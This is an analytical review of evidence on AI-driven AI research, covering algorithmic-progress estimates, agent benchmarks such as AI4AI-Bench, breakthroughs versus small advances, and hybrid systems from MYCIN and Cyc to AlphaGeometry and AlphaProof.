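AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, improves the infrastructure that AI runs on. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system then modifies the best programs further. One result made a key matrix calculation 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the model family that powers AlphaEvolve, by about 1 percent. Another result, a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

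These gains are valuable at Google's scale and feed back into the system that produced them, but the feedback is weak. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. Faster training also makes the next model cheaper to train, but not necessarily better at finding further savings.

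In both projects, specialists had set up the search for one purpose. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose agents will change a learning algorithm when they are free to choose. Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor to improve the training code of a published research project. The researchers then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a measure the agent had not been able to consult. The ten research projects covered different kinds of training, from reinforcement learning to shrinking a finished model.

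Six AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. In 124 of these, the new code did worse than the original. On a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0, the average was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. A perfect score is not achievable on every task, since one would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. The 124 attempts that made the code worse are therefore stronger evidence of weakness than the low average.

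In 141 of the 263 attempts that changed anything, the agents left the way the model learns untouched and adjusted settings such as the length of training or how often to save the model. In the other 122, they changed the objective, the training signal, the update rule or the data. These attempts scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The share of attempts with such changes rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 64 percent at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

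Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort mostly makes agents more willing to change how the model learns. That is plausible, but agents that reason for longer may also make better changes of every kind, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing to change the learning algorithm. An experiment could separate these two effects by instructing low-effort agents to change the learning algorithm and seeing whether their scores rise.

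## The historical record: breakthroughs against small advances

Like the agents in AI4AI-Bench, human researchers spend a lot of time on small adjustments to existing methods. A long enough series of these adjustments might lead to human-level AI if they produced most of the field's past progress. If a few large ideas produced most of it, reaching that level by accumulating advances probably depends on a person or system finding more such ideas.

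### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. If it falls threefold each year, it falls 243-fold (3⁵) in five years, so a score that took 243 units of compute in 2020 would take 1 unit in 2025.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to take an old model's score and find later models that match it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, by rebuilding 15 published models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. But the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold with the score chosen, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. This is because an old design can reach an easy score with a little extra compute but may not reach a hard one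 with any realistic amount.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to many published results at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known regularity:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, or error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective by a fixed percentage every year, and found the percentages that best fitted the data.

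Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews later estimates, which are also meant to cover post-training, and gives a higher figure.

| Source | Models | Yearly gain (range) | Same rate for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image | 1.7× | 13× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 100× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 140× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Language, all training | 10× (2–50×) | 100,000× |

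The ranges matter more than the central figures because compounding magnifies them. Over five years, Ho and colleagues' range runs from an 18-fold gain to a gain of about 10,000-fold. Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Still, by several methods of estimation, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of at least two or so each year.

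Some estimates, including the one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, are higher because they measure how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation requires a larger model that already exists, so these estimates are a poor guide to how fast the best systems improve.

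### The case for many small changes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) credits most progress to small changes, as Genewein and colleagues do. "Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart", and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic's model Claude is already good at this kind of work, so the company expects AI to speed up research even if it never becomes good at choosing research problems.

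Anthropic says that more compute and data might not give AI the judgment of a great researcher. Progress could then stall until someone found a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that AI companies often find changes that cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes find ones that cut it by a factor of 2, and occasionally find one that cuts it by a factor of 10. Thirteen of the smallest changes combined would save about as much compute as one of the largest, since 1.2¹³ is about 10.7.

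Nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, is a good example of what can happen without a change of paradigm. It matches the score of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

- 6× from cheaper hardware;
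- 5× from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware;
- 8× from better training data.

Excluding hardware, that is a hundredfold gain in seven years, and nanochat is still a transformer. But the breakdown is a guess, and some of the savings cannot continue indefinitely. For example, software that already uses a chip at full capacity cannot run any faster on it.

Small gains also combine to less than this arithmetic implies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of improvements separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the gain measured together was a factor of 7.9. Two changes may partly fix the same weakness, which is a problem for the proposal in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* that gains across some thirty sublevels could multiply.

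### Changes whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which changes had produced the large efficiency gains that others had estimated. They trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold, while the trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

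They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the leading language networks before the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. For each, the loss above an unavoidable minimum is roughly a/Cᵇ, where C is compute, and b is larger for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives

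advantage = k × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

where k is a constant, b₁ belongs to the LSTM and b₂ to the transformer. If b₁ were six-tenths of b₂, each hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about six. A change that affects only a, as most of the component changes seem to, saves the same factor at every scale.

The other change that mattered more at scale corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a formula that favoured larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow equally, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two recipes give similar results for small models, so the error had little effect until models became large.

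Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 11.7 doublings. The transformer accounts for 8.5 of these doublings, rebalancing model size and data for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4. The two large changes make up 88 percent of the total.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, or about 20 percent of all algorithmic gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 352, or 72 percent. The estimates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve steadily with time and that the transformer's advantage is nearly the same at every scale. But compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so an advantage that grows with compute also grows with time. Their method would count much of that growth as new algorithmic progress.

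*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and changed only its size until 2025. If its advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in those years, the method of Ho and colleagues would yield a tenfold algorithmic gain, even though nobody had improved an algorithm during that time.

Whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models gain 63 percent a year as compute grows when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

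Ho and colleagues knew that scale might matter, so they tried versions of their formula in which the exponents could change. These fitted the data almost as well, so the data cannot rule out that scale matters. They also noted that progress did not slow after 2018, which they took as evidence against the idea that the transformer was pivotal and later advances mattered less. But if the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute, the measured rate of progress would have stayed high anyway.

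Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that scale explains much of the measured gain, but their figures are uncertain. Their LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while their estimate for 2023 applies to about 10²², a hundred thousand times more. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the total gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

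*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possibility. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale *because* compute was growing while they searched. If so, the past pattern doesn't show what they would find with a fixed amount of compute.

Anthropic describes how often large ideas arrive and what researchers do in between, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each idea contributed. Both can be right, because a field can spend nearly all its time on small changes and still get most of its measured gains from two large ones.

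The small changes may also have made the large gains possible. Some of them barely reduce the number of operations but stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Without them, developers could not have trained transformers at the scales where the design has its greatest advantage.

A large contribution also doesn't prove that a breakthrough was indispensable. Compute budgets that grow fourfold a year take a little over four years to grow 352-fold. On this measure, a field that had kept the LSTM would have been at least four years behind, assuming that anyone could have trained LSTMs that large. The known-methods reading could still be right despite a delay of that length, but not if there were an ability that the old design could never reach.

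Small experiments can miss ideas that matter at scale, which is the more worrying point for the handover reading. An AI researcher that tested ideas only on small models would have seen almost no benefit from Chinchilla scaling. It would need either large experiments or a good way to predict which gains will grow with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) recommends that researchers always check whether a change improves the constant or the exponent. It also reports that enlarging a model during training reduces the compute needed by a larger factor as the budget grows, so the transformer was not the last idea whose benefit increases with scale.

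### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which may have contributed more to progress than most changes to the models did. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a typical public model design and a typical public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, again much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two factors.

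This supports the case for small changes, since improving a collection of text mostly means filtering it, training a model on the result and checking whether the model got better. An automated researcher could do much of that. But most of the newer collections are selected from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They did not test AI-written text, which might add to the stock.

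### Reasoning models: a breakthrough or an increment?

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the earlier model GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics.

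Progress also sped up at about this time. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. However, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

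Whether this was a breakthrough depends partly on whether we judge it by the novelty of its ingredients or the size of its effect. The ingredients were familiar. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and STaR had already trained a language model on its own successful reasoning in 2022. The effect was large, but enlarging the old method could match a tenfold saving in less than two years if compute budgets grew fourfold a year. The early reasoning models therefore don't clearly count as a breakthrough.

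Later reasoning models might represent a breakthrough, since the tenfold estimate covers only early models and a few tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* lists this kind of training among changes that cannot really be measured as gains in efficiency. If no practical amount of pretraining could produce what current reasoning models do, the change was a breakthrough, even though its parts were familiar. But experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities mostly suggest otherwise. They found that it mainly makes rare successes common. On present evidence, the change seems better described as an unusually large increment.

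That answer supports the known-methods reading, because it implies that a combination of existing methods roughly doubled the pace of progress on measured tasks seven years after the transformer. Other combinations might do the same. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so the combination also had to wait for larger models. More compute may therefore make other old ideas useful.

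If reasoning models were a breakthrough, the known-methods reading looks weaker, because the field would have needed a second large idea within seven years and might well need a third. The handover reading would then depend on whether AI could find that third idea. The history of reasoning models doesn't show whether it could, because people developed the method.

The gains may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that if larger reinforcement learning runs are driving recent progress, the pace of that progress depends on how long developers can keep enlarging the runs.

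### Cheaper tasks and new abilities

Nearly all these measurements track the resources needed to reach scores that some model has already reached. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates this efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. He objects to models of progress in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of the first GPT models.

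Greater efficiency can still lead to new abilities indirectly. A developer who needs 243 times less compute for an old result can put the saved compute into a much larger training run, and larger runs have often produced models that can do new things. But past gains on measured tasks do not show that this process will continue until AI can do nearly all intellectual work.

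## The record of systems that combine rules, tools and learning

A hybrid system might supply an ability that cheaper training does not. It could combine neural networks, which learn from examples but can make mistakes in long chains of exact reasoning, with hand-written rules, which are exact but don't learn. If some combination of the two is enough for human-level AI, the known-methods reading is right, even if neither is enough alone.

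### Expert systems and the cost of writing rules

An expert system has two main parts, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. A knowledge base holds rules about a subject, and an inference engine applies them. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. A simplified pair of rules for such a system might be:

1. If the patient's white cell count is very low, the patient's immune system is weak.
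2. If the patient's immune system is weak, consider infections that healthy people rarely get.

An engine given a low count can apply rule 1 and then rule 2. MYCIN mostly worked backwards. To decide whether to consider rare infections, it would find that rule 2 could settle the question and that rule 1 could settle the condition in rule 2, so it would ask the doctor for the count. It used the same chain of rules to explain its advice afterwards.

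MYCIN's real rules had more conditions and a certainty rating. *Knowledge Engineering*, another account of MYCIN, gives a rule with five conditions, such as the shape of the organism and where in the body it came from. If all five hold, the rule concludes with certainty 0.9 that the organism is a bacteroides. If the doctor is only 0.8 certain of one condition, the certainty of the conclusion drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

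An expert proposed each rule, and an engineer entered it and reran old cases to see what had broken. They discussed any failures, tried new cases and started again. MYCIN's developers had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules first, and some needed to know how the engine would use theirs. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, called this transfer of knowledge from expert to program a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

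Rule-based systems still needed work once they were in use. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway and colleagues (1987) studied XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. It had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and was getting harder to change, yet about half of its rules changed every year, or some 60 a week.

### Cyc

Cyc was the largest attempt to write knowledge by hand. Lenat expected this to be only the first stage, after which Cyc would know enough to learn by reading and running its own experiments. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated that writing Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took 2,000 person-years over four decades.

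In one example of Cyc's reasoning, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc must work out whether the person is smiling. It assumes the person is not smiling, then derives a contradiction from rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Each rule is true only by default, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Long arguments of this kind are fragile, as long tasks are, because small chances of error at each step add up.

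General rules saved Cyc's team an enormous amount of work. A single rule, that two groups of living things have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other, replaced about a hundred million statements about the 10,000 most common groups. General reasoning worked much less well. Cyc's all-purpose theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, for jobs such as balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly, and often wrote another reasoner.

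Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged possible insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. But its staff still prepared it for each client by interviewing experts, much as MYCIN's developers had done, and it never reached the second stage. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, is kinder and calls it a "magnificent experiment".

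It is hard to say exactly why Cyc fell short, because outsiders could not examine it. But language models make writing common-sense knowledge by hand look unnecessary. Current models easily answer questions about what everybody knows, such as whether cats can breathe, although Lenat and Marcus thought that text leaves such facts out.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc would check the model's statements, add steps of reasoning and explain the results, while the model would translate English into Cyc's formal language and draft new rules. GPT-3 made an easy-to-miss error in one such translation. The original question was about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, but in GPT-3's version the date was touching the object. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this error is weak evidence about what current models could do.

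### Ways to join rules with learning

One design, used in AlphaGo Zero, guides a symbolic search with a learned model. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to search without such guidance.

Another design lets a model call a tool that gives exact answers. In Program-Aided Language models, the model turns a question into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the model puts the answer into words. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. A model may get this wrong on its own, but it can look up the distance if it is connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers factual and mathematical questions.

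Developers can also build rules into training, by adding a penalty to the error that training reduces:

total error = prediction error + λ × (how far the output breaks the rules)

Suppose a network gives a picture a 90 percent chance of showing a cat but a 30 percent chance of showing an animal. This breaks the rule that every cat is an animal, so training applies a penalty that pushes the two numbers toward consistency. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Belle and Marcus warn that the network may still break the rule after training, because the penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them.

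Hybrid systems can learn from much less data than neural networks alone. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about their positions. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Mao says that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. The hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92 percent with a hundredth.

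### AlphaGeometry

Many proofs in geometry need a point that isn't in the problem statement. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and connect it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. Infinitely many points could be added, and deduction rules alone do not determine which one to add.

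Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, had a language model learn to choose. Their system, AlphaGeometry, made its own training data:

1. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions.
2. A symbolic engine, with hand-written rules of geometry and algebra, deduced everything it could from each set.
3. For each conclusion, the program traced back which conditions the proof had used. Some involved points that the proof needed but the statement of the theorem did not.
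4. The model trained on the resulting 100 million theorems and proofs, and then again on the 9 million that contained such extra points.

To solve a problem, the engine first deduces all it can. If it gets stuck, the model adds a point and the engine tries again.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, while its engine alone solved 14. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, soon solved 21 using only older symbolic methods, which suggests that learning contributed less than it first appeared.

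In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) then replaced the learned guide with random choice and also solved 25 problems. Their system HAGeo, which favours points where a geometric coincidence occurs, such as three lines meeting, solves 28. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger learned system that DeepMind had built in the meantime.

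| What chooses the extra points | Engine | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| GPT-4, a general language model | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
| Older hand-written heuristics | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's trained model | AlphaGeometry's | 25 (Duan and colleagues found one proof wrong) |
| Random choice | Duan and colleagues' | 25 |
| HAGeo's hand-written heuristics | Duan and colleagues' | 28 |
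| AlphaGeometry2's trained models | AlphaGeometry2's | 30 |

These results show that a good score on these problems does not require a neural network. They do not show that the learned guide is useless, because random choice was used with a better engine. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and handles a technique that the older one could not.

Much of AlphaGeometry2's improvement over AlphaGeometry depended on people. AlphaGeometry's formal language could express only 66 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the system solved 54 percent, or about 82 percent of those it could express. DeepMind's researchers extended the language to cover 88 percent, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84 percent. At the old success rate, the wider language alone would have raised the share solved to about 72 percent, assuming that the newly covered problems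 were no harder than the rest. By that rough estimate, 18 of the 30 points gained came from researchers extending the language. The old system could not have gained those points through more search, because it could not express the problems.

### AlphaProof, and the general models that followed

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof.

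1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.
2. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.
3. A loop like AlphaZero's then improved the network, with steps of a proof in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game.

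For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, trains on those, and then returns to the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2 percent with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7 percent with twelve hours. Training on variants raised this to 58.3 percent but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, a thousand times the computation of the twelve-hour search.

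At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and each of its solutions took two or three days.

General language models did better a year later. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time allowed to human contestants. The problems differ from year to year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the general models plainly needed much less help. Researchers have since used such models on open problems. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved one he had been working on for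 several weeks.

### The bitter lesson

Belle and Marcus argue that purely neural systems have limitations that may be impossible to fix. They need huge amounts of data, cannot guarantee that their outputs obey a rule, and perform worse in situations unlike their training. Adding a separate symbolic reasoner would make up for these limitations. Belle and Marcus think such hybrids are probably necessary for progress, though not sufficient.

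Ben Goertzel, who has worked on hybrid designs for decades, makes a stronger claim, which he calls *cognitive synergy*. He argues that when one component gets stuck, the others can supply what it needs, so the whole can do things that none of its parts could. AlphaGeometry is a fair illustration, though combining two kinds of AI was not enough by itself. Its engine solved only one more problem with GPT-4 than it did alone, and the large gain came from a model trained on the engine's own output. The help was also lopsided, because the model learned from the engine but never improved it.

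Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument on the other side in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that these systems keep losing to methods that use search and learning to take advantage of more computation. In 2025 he told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

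Sutton criticizes hand-made knowledge, not symbols in general. Lean is hand-made and symbolic, but it contains no advice on how to find a proof. It only checks whether a proof is correct, so it becomes more useful as search improves. The random method that rivaled AlphaGeometry also fits Sutton's lesson well, since guessing points with a fast engine is almost pure search. HAGeo fits it less well. Its few hand-written heuristics beat both random choice and the original AlphaGeometry's learned model, and came within two problems of AlphaGeometry2 without needing a graphics processor. In a narrow subject that people understand well, hand-made knowledge can still give good results with little computation.

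Today's agents run code, search the web and use proof checkers. Belle and Marcus count code interpreters as symbolic systems, though they note some debate over whether Python counts in the same way as a logic solver. By that definition, nearly every current agent is a hybrid, so the prediction that "the future is neuro-symbolic" has already come true and gives little guidance on what to build next. Belle and Marcus also make the more interesting claim that a language model cannot reason reliably without separate machinery. They base this on tests from 2022 to 2025, and the Olympiad results since then count heavily against it, at least for mathematics.

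People supplied much of the structure that agents use, including programming languages, test suites and libraries of proved theorems. Most of it is general-purpose, and people built much of it for their own use. Through learning, agents came to decide what to try, how to express it and when to call which tool, all of which expert systems needed people to do. On the question that matters most for human-level AI, then, Sutton's position is better supported so far. This also supports the known-methods reading, because the exact half of the hybrid already exists and doesn't depend on completing Cyc.

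### General ability from a network of specialists

Perhaps no single system has to reach human level. Drexler's market in AI services is one version of this idea. In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind called a similar idea "patchwork AGI". In their version, general ability may appear first in a network of agents with complementary skills.

The 2024 Olympiad entry was a small network of this kind. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry, AlphaProof handled the rest, and a general Gemini model generated possible answers for AlphaProof to prove or refute. The network reached medal level a year before single models reached gold, which fits the claim that such networks come first. But neither specialist could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and people had decided which system got which problem.

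Cyc's 1,100 reasoners had the same weakness, since a person had to notice each gap and write something to fill it. A network at human level would have to find and fill its own gaps across nearly all intellectual work. The computer scientist Brandon Colelough told *Nature* that a flexible "conductor", able to manage the parts in any field of knowledge, "would be AGI for me". That seems right, and it weakens the proposal somewhat, because a conductor that can split up an unfamiliar problem and recognise a bad answer needs much of the general ability that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. Current language models are the obvious candidates for conductor, so the network might well consist of one fairly general model and many narrow tools.

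### Who writes the new rules

Training can improve the learned part of a hybrid system, but improving the rules is harder, and people have usually done it. Experts and engineers wrote MYCIN's rules, Cycorp's staff wrote Cyc's, and DeepMind's researchers extended AlphaGeometry's formal language.

Lenat and Marcus sketched a way to automate writing rules for Cyc. A language model would translate ordinary sentences into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc would check whether it could already prove or disprove each one. Cyc would also turn statements it already held into English and have the model translate them back. Since the correct translation is known, each mistake would become a training example. As the model got better at drafting rules, Cyc would acquire more of them, which would provide more training material.

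Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, have tried part of this with a different knowledge-based system. When their program finds a gap in its knowledge while analysing a text, a language model proposes new words and concepts, and the program automatically checks them against its existing constraints. This is only an initial experiment. The check can catch a proposal that contradicts existing knowledge, but a false statement that contradicts nothing will pass. If a system accepts enough of those, it will start using them to check later proposals.

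Mathematics does not have this problem. Once Lean has checked a theorem, a system can add it to its library as a new rule with no risk that it is false. The learned part can therefore write an unlimited number of new rules without human help. Most would be worthless, however, and Lean's check does not identify which. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof as working within a fixed library of concepts, and they leave inventing new concepts and judging which are interesting to future research. Lenat's Eurisko had the same difficulty with mathematical concepts.

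Software lies somewhere in between. A coding agent can write itself a new tool, as the self-editing agents did, and tests can show whether the tool works on the cases they cover. The tool is a set of exact rules, so today's agents are the first hybrids whose learned part routinely extends their symbolic part, which neither MYCIN nor Cyc could do.

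## Tests of whether a new idea is still missing

Several well-known researchers think today's language models lack something that no tool can supply, and that fixing this will take a new idea. They name four main gaps: continuing to learn after training, learning from few examples, forming new concepts from raw data, and understanding the physical world. There are tests relevant to each gap, some much more direct than others.

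### Learning that continues after training

Sutton puts the most weight on continual learning. In an October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected even to the term, because for people and animals "all learning is continual". He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, a former student, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with most work on self-training.

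An ordinary neural network that keeps learning can suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites parameters that old skills depend on, and *loss of plasticity*, in which the network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the last, about the same as a much simpler linear model. They preserved the network's ability to learn with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random values.

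Sutton now says the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured the network's performance only on each new task, not on earlier ones. The network was also tiny by current standards. SEAL, the language model that wrote its own training material, forgot earlier tasks after a series of updates.

Developers mostly avoid the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged and having agents keep notes. Notes work well for facts and strategies, and in one comparison a single page of them outperformed more elaborate self-improvement methods. They may work less well for skills, just as reading instructions is a poor substitute for practicing the piano. *My research agenda and work* argues that developers will probably add continual learning and better self-management to language models, and that this is the most likely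 route to very powerful AI. If so, whatever is missing would add to the current paradigm rather than replace it.

### Learning from few examples

Babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than language models, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion words, a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because these models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

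François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, builds tests around this definition. He once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a criticism of the industry's focus on language models that Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

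ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that tries every possibility scores poorly even if it finishes. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

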